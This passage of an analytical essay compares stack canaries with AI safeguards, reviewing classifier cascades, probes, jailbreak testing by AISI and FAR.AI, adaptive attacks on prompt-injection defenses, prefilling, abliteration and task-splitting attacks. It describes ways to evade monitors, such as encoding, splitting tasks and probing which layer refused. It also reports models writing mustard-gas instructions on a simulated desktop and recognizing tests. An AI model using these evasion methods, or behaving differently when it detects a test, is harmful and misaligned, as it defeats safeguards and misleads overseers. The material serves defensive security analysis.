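The researchers paid outsiders to attack each design. They called a jailbreak high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The table shows the computing power used by the safeguards alone, as a percentage of what the separate classifiers use.

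| Design | Computing cost | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The computing overhead has fallen sharply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final version's overhead at about 1% of the computing for Claude Opus 4 traffic, nearly as little as a stack canary adds to a large program.

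The evidence for greater security is weaker. At the rate found for the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk jailbreaks on average. If discoveries are independent, the same rate would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The protected model, the questions and the payments also changed between tests.

Participants in the program found no universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,736 hours. But they had also found none for the two-classifier cascade, and expert testers outside the program did find one, using automated tools and substantial effort.

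### OpenAI's filters

OpenAI also uses a first stage that takes little compute and a second that takes more. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage is a fast classifier that identifies the topic, such as whether the content is about biology. Anthropic's first stage screens for attempts to get harmful material.

An attacker facing a topic filter has to hide the subject altogether, which is probably harder than making a biology question look innocent. The filter also sends every biology student's homework to the second stage, which uses OpenAI's computing time, but the student is refused only if the second stage wrongly flags the homework.

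### How long experts need

AISI tests companies' safeguards by posing as an attacker and measuring how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards, using a jailbreak that was already public. The later system took them more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

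AISI attributes this kind of progress to added layers of protection, including new safety training, monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks. AISI still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

The improvement was also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) says that a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Greater capability alone didn't make models much safer. In AISI's data, scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

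In 2026 AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the result, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The security company Penligent, summarizing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, says AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours. The testers had far more access than an ordinary customer.

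The times of six hours for cybersecurity and seven for biology don't show a trend, because the subjects and the testers' access differed. The increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours is better evidence of one, though it compares only two systems. AISI expects a beginner would need far longer than its experts. Researchers have found that attackers can defeat the layers one after another, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

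### What the layers have in common

Sharma and colleagues measured how much protection each layer adds, using a sample of prompts from the prototype's testers. A model with no protection gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, probably because the testers had changed many questions to get past the safeguards. Refusal training reduced the rate to 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

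The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had passed both the refusal training and the input classifier. Refusal training stopped only about one attack in eight, but the testers had written their prompts to beat the whole system, which probably means few of the prompts were easy to refuse.

Still, Anthropic's layers have a lot in common. The prototype's classifiers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they protected, and the later ones came from smaller Claude models, so a disguise that works on one may work on another. All the classifiers also learn from examples generated from a written list, so they may all miss anything the list leaves out.

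The probe is the defense most closely tied to the protected model, because it reads that model's own activations. Its training labels came from another Claude classifier. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues found that, on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers. The attempts came from a fixed collection, so the results don't show what would happen if an attacker tried to fool both the probe and the classifier.

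An attacker may have to fool only the probe. The classifier, which is stronger but takes more compute, scores only the exchanges that the probe passes on, about 5.5% of traffic. Anthropic argues that a model's activations are harder to manipulate than its answers, and the low threshold also makes the probe harder to evade. But if an attack keeps the probe's score below that threshold for the whole answer, the classifier never runs.

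AISI also points out that an attacker can get past a small monitor by using a language or code that the main model understands but the monitor doesn't. A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack unless its monitor improves too.

The layers also share the software that connects them. In the 2025 bounty program, a fault in this software let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer, which made one tester appear to have found a universal jailbreak.

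*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) separates "soft" enforcement, which relies on a model's judgment and can't guarantee success, from "hard" enforcement by fixed rules. Refusal training, probes and classifiers are soft. The check on edited conversations and a list of approved accounts are hard, so clever wording won't get a request past them. But neither can detect whether a correctly formatted request from an approved customer is harmful.

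Account monitoring falls between classifiers and interface limits. A ban is a fixed rule, but if the company chooses which accounts to ban by looking for repeated classifier triggers, it will miss an attack that never triggers them. Monitoring should work best against people who are still developing a jailbreak, since they usually fail many times first, but it may miss someone who receives a finished one.

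Feedback can also help an attacker tell which layer refused a request. Opus 5.5's refusal marker shows that a classifier blocked the request, and in which policy area, while a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. Honest customers need this information to handle errors. An attacker could use it to work on one layer at a time, much as attackers guess a stack canary one byte at a time, but would risk losing the account.

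### What legitimate users pay

The final version of Anthropic's classifiers flagged 0.05% of Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a month-long trial. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Most of that drop came before the new design, since the separate classifiers in the 2026 comparison refused only 0.073%. The final version refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

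Refusals are also spread unevenly across users, which an average over all traffic doesn't show. The 2025 classifiers affected harmless chemistry questions more noticeably than other requests. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader list of weapons topics, it refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. In the later work, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemist or biologist may therefore be refused far more often than once in 2,000 requests, while someone who uses Claude to write letters may never be refused.

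With Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges for some requests refused before the answer begins, depending on the kind of refusal, and every refusal counts toward the customer's usage limit. Another model can take over, but most other models can't read Opus 5.5's reasoning and have to continue without it.

The interface limits affect developers whose requests are harmless. Many programs put the current time in the system prompt, delete old reminders or drop the oldest messages when a conversation gets long. Each of these edits invalidates the reasoning blocks that follow. Anthropic offers replacements, such as adding instructions partway through a conversation, but developers have to find the edits in their programs and rewrite them. Refusal training and classifiers require no such work from customers. Older accounts are exempt by default on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, but Anthropic says later models will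 enforce the check for everyone.

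## How a protection that passes its tests can mislead

A protection can pass its tests and still fail in use. The tests may only replay old attacks, the protection may cover less than it appears to, or someone may draw a broader conclusion than the tests support. All three have happened with both stack canaries and AI safeguards.

### Testing on old attacks

StackGuard stopped all eight exploits in its 1998 test, but nobody had written those exploits to get around a canary. Many tests of AI defenses have the same weakness, because researchers replay old prompts or run a standard attack program.

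In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The table gives the best result from an automated attack.

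| Defense | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by automated search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on known attacks | every case tested |
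| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate classifier to detect attacks | over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to detect attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a secret survives reading the input | every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. Comparing each rate with earlier test results is more informative. One benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate.

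The automated attacks ran in a loop in which a program proposed attacks, scored them, and used the best to produce the next batch. In one version a language model rewrote the most successful attacks, and in another, training adjusted the attacking model itself. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 people. On a subset of the tests, the rewriting program succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded on every test.

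Data Sentinel resembles a stack canary. It asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats the text as an attack if the model doesn't. Nasr and colleagues found text that passed this check but redefined the user's task, so a model asked to judge the mood of a message classified it as spam or normal instead. The yaSSL overflow had similarly reached the return address without changing the canary.

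Secrecy gave MELON little protection. The defense relies partly on the attacker not knowing the prompt it uses for its second run, but an attacker with no knowledge of the defense still succeeded 76% of the time. One who knew how it worked succeeded 95% of the time.

The study shows that attackers can break these defenses, but not how much work a real attack would take. The researchers assumed ample computing power and gave some attacks access to a classifier's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. They still consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated attackers, and a defense that fails 95% of the time in the study might stop most people who copy a prompt from a website. In May 2026, a test of TAR and SEAM, two defenses for open-weight models, found a similar problem.

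Even a test with an adaptive attacker can go out of date. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, Opus 4.5, had resisted every attack in a test of prompt injection during computer use when it reasoned first. Anthropic then obtained a stronger automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Against the same model, this attacker succeeded on 28.0% of single attempts and, with 200 attempts at each goal, achieved 78.6% of its goals.

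Opus 4.6 did better on single attempts, at 17.8%, but no better over 200 attempts. Adding Anthropic's other safeguards lowered the single-attempt rate to 9.7% and the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. All the 200-attempt results for computer use are multiples of one-fourteenth, so the test probably had 14 goals, and the safeguards probably stopped the attacker from achieving three of them. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the test used simple scenarios in which the model could always find the hidden instructions.

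### Protection that is on but missing

For years, GCC could add canaries to a program for 64-bit Arm processors and still leave some of its buffers unprotected. Tom Hebb of Meta and Maria Markstedter of Azeria Labs found the flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2023-4039* (2023). It became public in September 2023.

A C function can use a variable-length array or the alloca function to create a dynamic buffer, whose size is set while the program runs. GCC's canary protected fixed-size buffers but not dynamic ones (Suckevicz, 2023, *CVE-2023-4039 gcc*).

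The cause was how GCC arranged data on the stack. On these processors, it put fixed-size buffers above the function's saved registers, which can include the return address, and dynamic buffers below them. Overflows run upward, so an overflow from a fixed-size buffer hit the canary before any saved registers, but one from a dynamic buffer reached the saved registers first.

Suppose a program receives a message with a stated length of 20 bytes, creates a dynamic buffer of that size, and then copies in 60 bytes. The extra bytes can replace the return address without touching the canary. When the function ends, the canary check passes and the processor jumps to the attacker's address.

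The flaw affected every GCC release up to that point. Arm examined the clang compiler and GCC's output for 32-bit Arm processors, and believed both were unaffected. LWN's *A GCC -fstack-protector vulnerability on arm64* (2023) argues that dynamic buffers may need protection more than other variables because they are almost always arrays, while many fixed-size variables hold a single number or pointer. The Linux kernel was probably unaffected because its developers had already stopped using variable-length arrays.

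A developer could easily have missed the gap, because the compiler accepted the option that turns canaries on and a test with a fixed-size buffer would have passed. According to a bug report on Launchpad, Ubuntu's developers tested fixed-size and dynamic buffers separately when they checked the fix.

To fix the flaw, GCC's developers moved all of a function's variables below its saved registers and put the canary in between. Software developers then had to recompile their programs. The new layout would have worsened a flaw in another protection, which is supposed to stop a growing stack from skipping over a guard page, an inaccessible block of memory at the stack's edge. That protection could previously fail only if a function call had thousands of arguments, but with the new layout, 64 kilobytes of local variables would have been enough, so GCC's developers fixed both flaws together.

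The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-4039 Detail* marks the flaw as disputed because the GCC project calls it a missed hardening bug rather than a vulnerability in itself. The project's position is reasonable, since an attacker still needs an overflow in the program. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, closed its own report as "not a bug" but later shipped the fix as an enhancement, according to its *gcc-toolset-13-gcc*. These labels don't help a developer who turned on canaries and assumed they covered every buffer.

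Refusal training can have similar gaps when customers use a model in a setting the developer hasn't tested much. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a small trial in which another AI model gave Opus 4.6 harmful tasks on a simulated desktop with ordinary office programs. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote detailed instructions in a spreadsheet for making mustard gas. In another, it helped with the accounts of what appeared to be a gang involved in serious crimes.

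Some of these kinds of misuse were much rarer or absent in text conversations. Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same trial, so the weakness existed before Anthropic tested for it. Anthropic concluded that its usual alignment training is probably less effective when a model operates a graphical interface. Its *Sabotage Risk Report*, published the same month, describes both models as having "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in this setting.

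Anthropic's regular test of harmful computer tasks showed little sign that a model might write chemical weapon instructions in a spreadsheet. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both refused about 88% of the time. The test concentrates on surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse of online services, so it could easily miss this kind of failure.

The gap in Claude's training was probably less complete than the one in GCC. GCC gave dynamic buffers no working canary, whereas Claude still refused most of the harmful tasks in the regular test. The trial produced examples but no failure rate, so the size of the problem is unclear.

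Later results don't settle whether Anthropic has closed the gap, because they compare newer models with one another on regular tests and don't repeat the February trial. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 matched or beat Opus 4.8 across its tests of agents, which include malicious computer use. Anthropic also places Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on computer-use safety.

Refusal rates are hard to compare over time. Haiku 4.5 refused 77.7% of harmful computer tasks in the February results but only 58.9% in the later ones, probably because the tasks or the grading had become stricter. Opus 5.5's lower rate than Opus 4.6's (79.5% compared with 88.3%) therefore may not mean that it is worse at refusing.

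A protection can also be missing when a model is used outside the product that supplies it. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on 49 malicious prompts in Claude Code, its programming tool, with 10 tries each. The model refused 83.2% of the time without extra instructions and 99.6% with them, including a reminder to consider whether a file is malicious. Anthropic uses these instructions in Claude Code. A company that builds its own programming tool on Opus 4.6 without similar instructions may get a refusal rate closer to 83.2%.

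### Conclusions that go beyond the test

StackGuard's developers went beyond their test results when they suggested that administrators could stop rushing to install patches. They had tested StackGuard against eight old exploits, so the results couldn't show what would happen once attackers knew about canaries.

Treating an AI model's high refusal rate as proof that it lacks dangerous abilities would be a similar mistake. Anthropic avoids this in its release process by testing versions without refusal training as well as the final model. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the highest score from any version. An internal team then critiqued the findings, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's scaling policy decided which level of protection the model needed.

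Safeguards matter more once a model has dangerous abilities. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is generally available and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Making the model generally available therefore depends partly on those safeguards working, so a test that overstates how well they work could do more harm than it would with a weaker model.

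Some release decisions also rely on judgment because the tests have become too easy. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set for ruling out a higher level of risk from automated AI research. The company instead used its impressions of how the model handled long tasks and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out this level confidently, and promised sabotage risk reports so it wouldn't have to depend on such judgments.

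The report for Opus 4.6 is close to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. It concludes that the risk of the model itself taking actions that lead to a catastrophe is "very low but not negligible." This conclusion does not cover harm in which people's deliberate misuse plays a central role. The report mentions the misuse on the simulated desktop only as evidence about how the model behaves.

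Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* opened with the misuse, then explained that the risk assessment mainly covered actions by the models themselves. Someone who saw only the words "very low" might think they also applied to criminals using Claude.

METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, found in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. In a second review, of a March version, METR (2026) agreed with the overall conclusion but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

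Test results may also overstate how well a model behaves in real use, because the model can sometimes recognize a test. AISI showed Opus 4.6 pairs of conversations, one real and one from a test. The model identified the test 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 50% for random guessing. Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognizing a test and estimated that recognizing tests modestly reduced its cooperation with misuse. The effect seems small so far, but a refusal rate from an obvious test is less reliable than one from a realistic test.

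### Whether a cheap default delays better protection

False assurance would be especially harmful if it led developers to put off stronger protections. Canaries were common long before Google began to favor memory-safe languages for Android in 2019, which is consistent with such a delay. But stronger protections also slowed programs down or broke existing code, and developers would have faced those problems even without canaries. Better evidence would be a case where a developer rejected a stronger protection because canaries seemed good enough.

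Prefilling is a more recent example. Qi and colleagues pointed out the risk in 2024, but Anthropic didn't withdraw the feature until 2026. It now describes prefilling as a significant avenue for misuse in its earlier models. Confidence in refusal training may have contributed to the delay, but Anthropic also had another reason to wait, since withdrawing the feature would inconvenience customers.

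### Reporting an imperfect protection

Developers can prevent false assurance by reporting a protection's weaknesses. Anthropic published the computer-use problem and the stronger attacker's high success rates. It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious programming requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but refused harmless ones more often.

Anthropic's new safeguards for web browsing are another example. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in one of 389 scenarios (0.26%) with the old safeguards and three (0.77%) with the new ones, but the new ones raised false alarms one-fifteenth as often in ordinary use. A company could reasonably accept that tradeoff, and customers can judge it for themselves because Anthropic published both results.

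This kind of openness still depends heavily on the company. Anthropic ran most of these tests itself and removed some text from the public version of the sabotage report, though METR saw an unredacted copy. Axios notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI companies lack incentives to be honest about the risks because so much money and power is at stake.

Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can never prove a defense is robust. It can only try hard to break the defense and fail. They recommend giving human attackers the details of the defense and making it easy for outsiders to try their own attacks. A report on such a test is most useful if it includes:

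- **The setup.** Readers need to know the model version, the interface, the system prompt, the reasoning setting and any safeguards outside the model.
- **The attackers.** The report should describe what they knew about the defense, what feedback they received, and how many hours, tries and computing resources they used.
- **One try and many.** The report should give success rates for a single attempt and for repeated attempts. The number of separate goals also matters, because one success changes a percentage much more when there are 14 goals than when there are 1,000.
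- **The judging.** Attacks can exploit an automated judge's mistakes. Nasr and colleagues checked by hand that theirs hadn't done so.
- **The costs.** These include wrongly refused requests, delays and extra computing.
- **Older models on the current test.** Without Haiku 4.5's two scores, the lower refusal rate for Opus 5.5 would look like a clear decline.
- **What the test left out.** A report on GCC's canaries that said "fixed-size buffers only" would have told developers to check the dynamic ones.
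- **The decision that depends on the result.** A failure rate that is acceptable for a filter against spam may be far too high for one that guards instructions for making a weapon.

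## Where the comparison between software and AI safety holds and fails

Stack canaries and refusal training can each fail in several ways, depending on which of their assumptions an attacker breaks.

| Defense and way around it | What it protects | Assumption | Access the attacker needs | Repair | What the default still achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary, information leak | Return address | The attacker doesn't know the canary | Inputs and outputs of a program with a second bug | Fix the leak, or check returns against a second copy | Stops a lone overflow with no leak |
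| Canary, byte-by-byte guessing | Return address | Failed guesses reveal little | Connections to a server that reuses its canary | New canary for each worker process | Forces hundreds of visible crashes |
| Refusal training, jailbreak | The model's refusal | Requests resemble the training examples | Chat window or API | Training on attacks, classifiers | Turns away nearly all direct requests |
| Refusal training, prefilling | The model's refusal | The model writes its own first words | An API that accepts prefills, or the weights | Withdraw prefilling, or train on recovery examples | Works where users can't write the answer |
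| Refusal training, fine-tuning or abliteration | The model's refusal | The weights stay as the developer left them | A fine-tuning service (for fine-tuning only), or the weights | Limits on hosted fine-tuning; no reliable repair for open weights | Covers people who use the model unaltered |

In every case, the defense guards one step toward the attacker's goal, and the attacker reaches the goal through a different step. For example, the yaSSL attack started writing to memory past the canary. Similarly, a prefill starts the model's answer past the point where the model would normally refuse.

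An attacker who knows every route to a goal needs only the effort that the easiest one takes. Making an open-weight model 100 times harder to jailbreak therefore adds almost no protection against someone who can prefill its answers with a few lines of code.

### The arms race over memory corruption

Williams-King and colleagues argue that safety fine-tuning is repeating the long contest over memory corruption. In both cases, an attacker can write almost anything into a space that also holds the system's own data or instructions. They conclude that defenders can't win by patching while data and commands mix this freely. Software developers got past this problem by changing the environment, for example by moving to memory-safe languages.

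They also argue that attacks take far less effort than defenses. A new jailbreak is only a new piece of text, while a new defense usually takes research and retraining. They say a one-line request to disregard earlier instructions got around system prompts on OpenAI's models for 22 months. They add that about 9,000 papers on images altered to fool image classifiers produced no satisfactory long-term defense.

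Ordinary software has the same imbalance. Professional programs average 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, by one estimate, and an attacker may need only one. NASA got a 400,000-line program down to 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines, which is about four bugs instead of at least 6,000. But it spends about $30 million a year on that program.

The paper relies mostly on analogy, and its own trials are brief. In one, a model answered a forbidden question in Base64, but the answer decoded to near nonsense, so bypassing the refusal produced nothing useful. The paper also claims that no effective memory defense has ever withstood further scrutiny, which is too strong because canaries still stop some overflows.

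### The prediction in 2026

Williams-King and colleagues predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers adopted more principled defenses, meaning systems designed for security from the start, ideally with mathematical guarantees. The leading models of 2026 still depend on safeguards added afterward, so the prediction can be checked.

Attackers kept getting past the protections. According to Digital Watch, AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 made the model give forbidden answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including when it worked as an agent over several turns.

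But the effort needed to jailbreak a model now varies greatly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI attacked four leading models with a toolkit that recombined known jailbreak techniques, using several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

A universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that worked in every area tested, cost $58 to develop for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attack on Grok 4.5 for cybersecurity alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one the same way would cost more than $14,000.

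These figures describe a low-effort attacker using one toolkit. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. AISI's experts, who had more access, reportedly broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, so resisting the toolkit doesn't make a model secure.

The prediction was therefore right that skilled attackers would still succeed, but wrong if it meant that attacks would stay easy everywhere. The best-defended models also became harder to attack through the kind of retrofitting that Williams-King and colleagues distrusted, in which developers add classifiers and monitors around a trained model. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers already had defenses against.

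Defense still costs far more than attack. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch. But a company pays for a safeguard once and can use it against every attacker.

### An exact check and a judgment about harm

A canary check tests whether two numbers are equal, and the result doesn't depend on who sent the input or why. No such test exists for harmful requests, because their harm depends on meaning and context. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that nobody can know the full set of harmful intents in advance, so a developer can't specify it to a monitor.

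A dispute over Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, shows how much this matters. Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.

Anthropic considered the work routine defensive security. In its own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had received the report from Anthropic, said the government's response seemed out of proportion to the findings. Experts can also disagree about whether a stack canary matters, but a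 program can check whether the canary has changed without relying on their judgment.

Anthropic deals with the uncertainty by blocking many requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. Because of this margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Much of the burden falls on security professionals, because their legitimate work looks most like an attack.

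Developers have also begun to grade jailbreaks much as they grade software flaws. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The scale gives a jailbreak zero to three points each for how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

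The scale gives the most weight to added capability, measured against what people can already do with other tools. The same jailbreak could therefore score high in 2026 and zero in 2028, without any change to the model or the prompt. The forum advised against relying on the draft while it was collecting comments.

### Patches and released weights

The Fable 5 dispute also shows that a company can suspend a hosted model and update its safeguards after release. The export controls required Anthropic to check users' nationality, but it had no reliable way to do so and suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. The classifier flags more harmless coding requests than before, but Anthropic can keep adjusting it.

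A developer can't fix model weights that people have already downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but the old copies still work. Old software stays in use too, including programs that nobody recompiled after GCC fixed its canary flaw. But the person running vulnerable software is usually the potential victim and has a reason to install the patch, while the person running an open-weight model may be the attacker and have a reason to keep the old version.

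According to CybersecAsia, the US standards agency NIST advises developers to keep testing and updating instead of aiming for perfect prevention. That is reasonable for a hosted model. A developer who releases weights has to do much more of the testing beforehand, because users can decline later updates.

Open-weight models also limit how long safeguards on hosted models can keep a capability from attackers. The AI Security Institute found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Even a short delay gives software developers time to fix flaws, but the delay seems to be shrinking.

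### What a failed attempt costs

A wrong canary guess crashes a process, while an attacker whose prompt is refused usually loses only a few seconds and a small fee. A hosted model therefore resembles a forking server, which keeps the same canary after each crash, so an attacker can keep guessing.

Account bans can make refusals harder to get around. Suppose each prompt has a 0.1% chance of working and the provider bans an account after 20 failures. An attacker then has a 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, chance of succeeding with each account, and needs about 50 accounts on average. Whether this stops anyone depends on how hard it is to open a new account. OpenAI is also more cautious with accounts it considers higher-risk.

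A successful jailbreak is also easier to reuse than a leaked canary. A canary value leaked from one machine is no help on another, but every customer of a hosted model uses the same weights, so a prompt that works for one person may work for thousands. Some jailbreaks transfer between models, so an attacker can look for them on an open-weight model, where no provider can ban anyone, before trying them on a hosted one.

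### Whether AI safety has a structural fix

Memory-safe languages work because the flaw they prevent can be defined exactly. Whatever a program is for, it must not read or write outside the memory it is entitled to use. This rule covers even inputs that nobody has tested. *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026) points out that a program taking one megabyte of input has more possible inputs than anyone could ever try. It also notes that fixing memory safety would still leave serious problems at other levels.

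AI agents can also benefit from memory-safe languages. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends them for the software that runs an agent's tools and enforces its permissions, and recommends restricted languages that make an add-on's behavior harder to conceal. But an agent written in a memory-safe language can still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or trust someone it shouldn't.

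Separating instructions from data, as Williams-King and colleagues recommend, could be a structural fix for instructions hidden in the data. It would do much less about deliberate misuse, because a user who directly asks for help with a weapon is someone who is supposed to give the model instructions.

Researchers have also proposed AI systems that come with guarantees. In one proposal, the AI would have to prove that an action is safe, and a simple program would check the proof. The check could be reliable even if nobody understood how the AI found the proof. But someone would first have to define safety mathematically, and human intentions are hard to formalize. Another proposal is to estimate an upper limit on the probability of harm and refuse when it is too high, which avoids the need for certainty but can't provide an absolute guarantee.

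Memory-safe languages remove the flaw that allows buffer overflows, but no known method does the same for misuse of a general model. Filtering the training data comes closest, but it can't prevent harms that require only ordinary skills.

### Limits on filtering by meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that some of these difficulties are fundamental. They describe a filter as a function that passes a text x if it belongs to a permitted set P and otherwise replaces it with a refusal. They focus mainly on filters that judge what a text means rather than look for particular words.

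Glukhov and colleagues begin with Rice's theorem, a result about computation. No algorithm can decide correctly for every possible program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter therefore can't correctly sort all possible programs into malicious and harmless ones. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because they have limited memory.

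Undecidability also doesn't rule out a structural fix. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will access memory out of bounds, but Rust gets around this by rejecting some safe programs and checking array accesses as others run. A filter could likewise block any program it can't judge, but it would still need a definition of "malicious" as exact as the definition of "out of bounds."

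Their next argument does apply to texts of limited length. Suppose a user knows a reversible code g, and the model can follow instructions to apply it. An encoded harmful answer is still harmful to that user, so

if x is not in P, then g(x) must not be in P.

Suppose the filter permits text A and blocks text B. The user might have told the model to use a code in which A stands for B, and A would then give the user everything in B. A filter that sees only the answer can't rule this out for any text, so it would have to block everything to be certain of blocking harmful content.

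The proof assumes that the model applies any code perfectly and that the filter has no access to the instructions. An attacker who doesn't yet know the harmful answer also can't choose a code that turns it into a particular innocent sentence, so they would have to use a general code, whose output may look suspicious. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't cover filters that read the request and answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. They also didn't study methods that read the model's internal activations.

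### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues' third argument may matter more in practice. They call it a mosaic prompt. A harmful result w can consist of harmless parts e₁, …, eₙ put together according to some structure S:

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ).

An attacker can split a harmful task into parts, request each in a separate conversation, and assemble them afterward. For example, an attack that secretly records someone's typing could combine a keystroke logger, a function that emails a file, and a message asking the victim to open an attachment. Each part has legitimate uses, so a filter that checks them one at a time can't detect their combined purpose.

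An attacker who splits a task into parts has to know how the parts fit together, and splitting helps only when the parts contain something the attacker lacks. A model that can write every letter of the alphabet does not help an attacker learn a secret, because someone who knew how to arrange the letters would already have the answer.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested an attack in which one model splits a task into innocent-looking questions, puts them to a stronger model, and uses the answers to attempt the original task. The method needed no jailbreak. It helped modestly with cybersecurity questions and more with biology questions.

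Agents make it easier to split up a harmful task because they can carry out the parts as well as explain them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) contains 253 harmful agent tasks, each divided into three to nine subtasks. The division separates a capability, such as sending a file, from the details that would make its use harmful. In *Magnet* (2026), an expert split each task and a fresh assistant handled each part, so no assistant received the whole attack.

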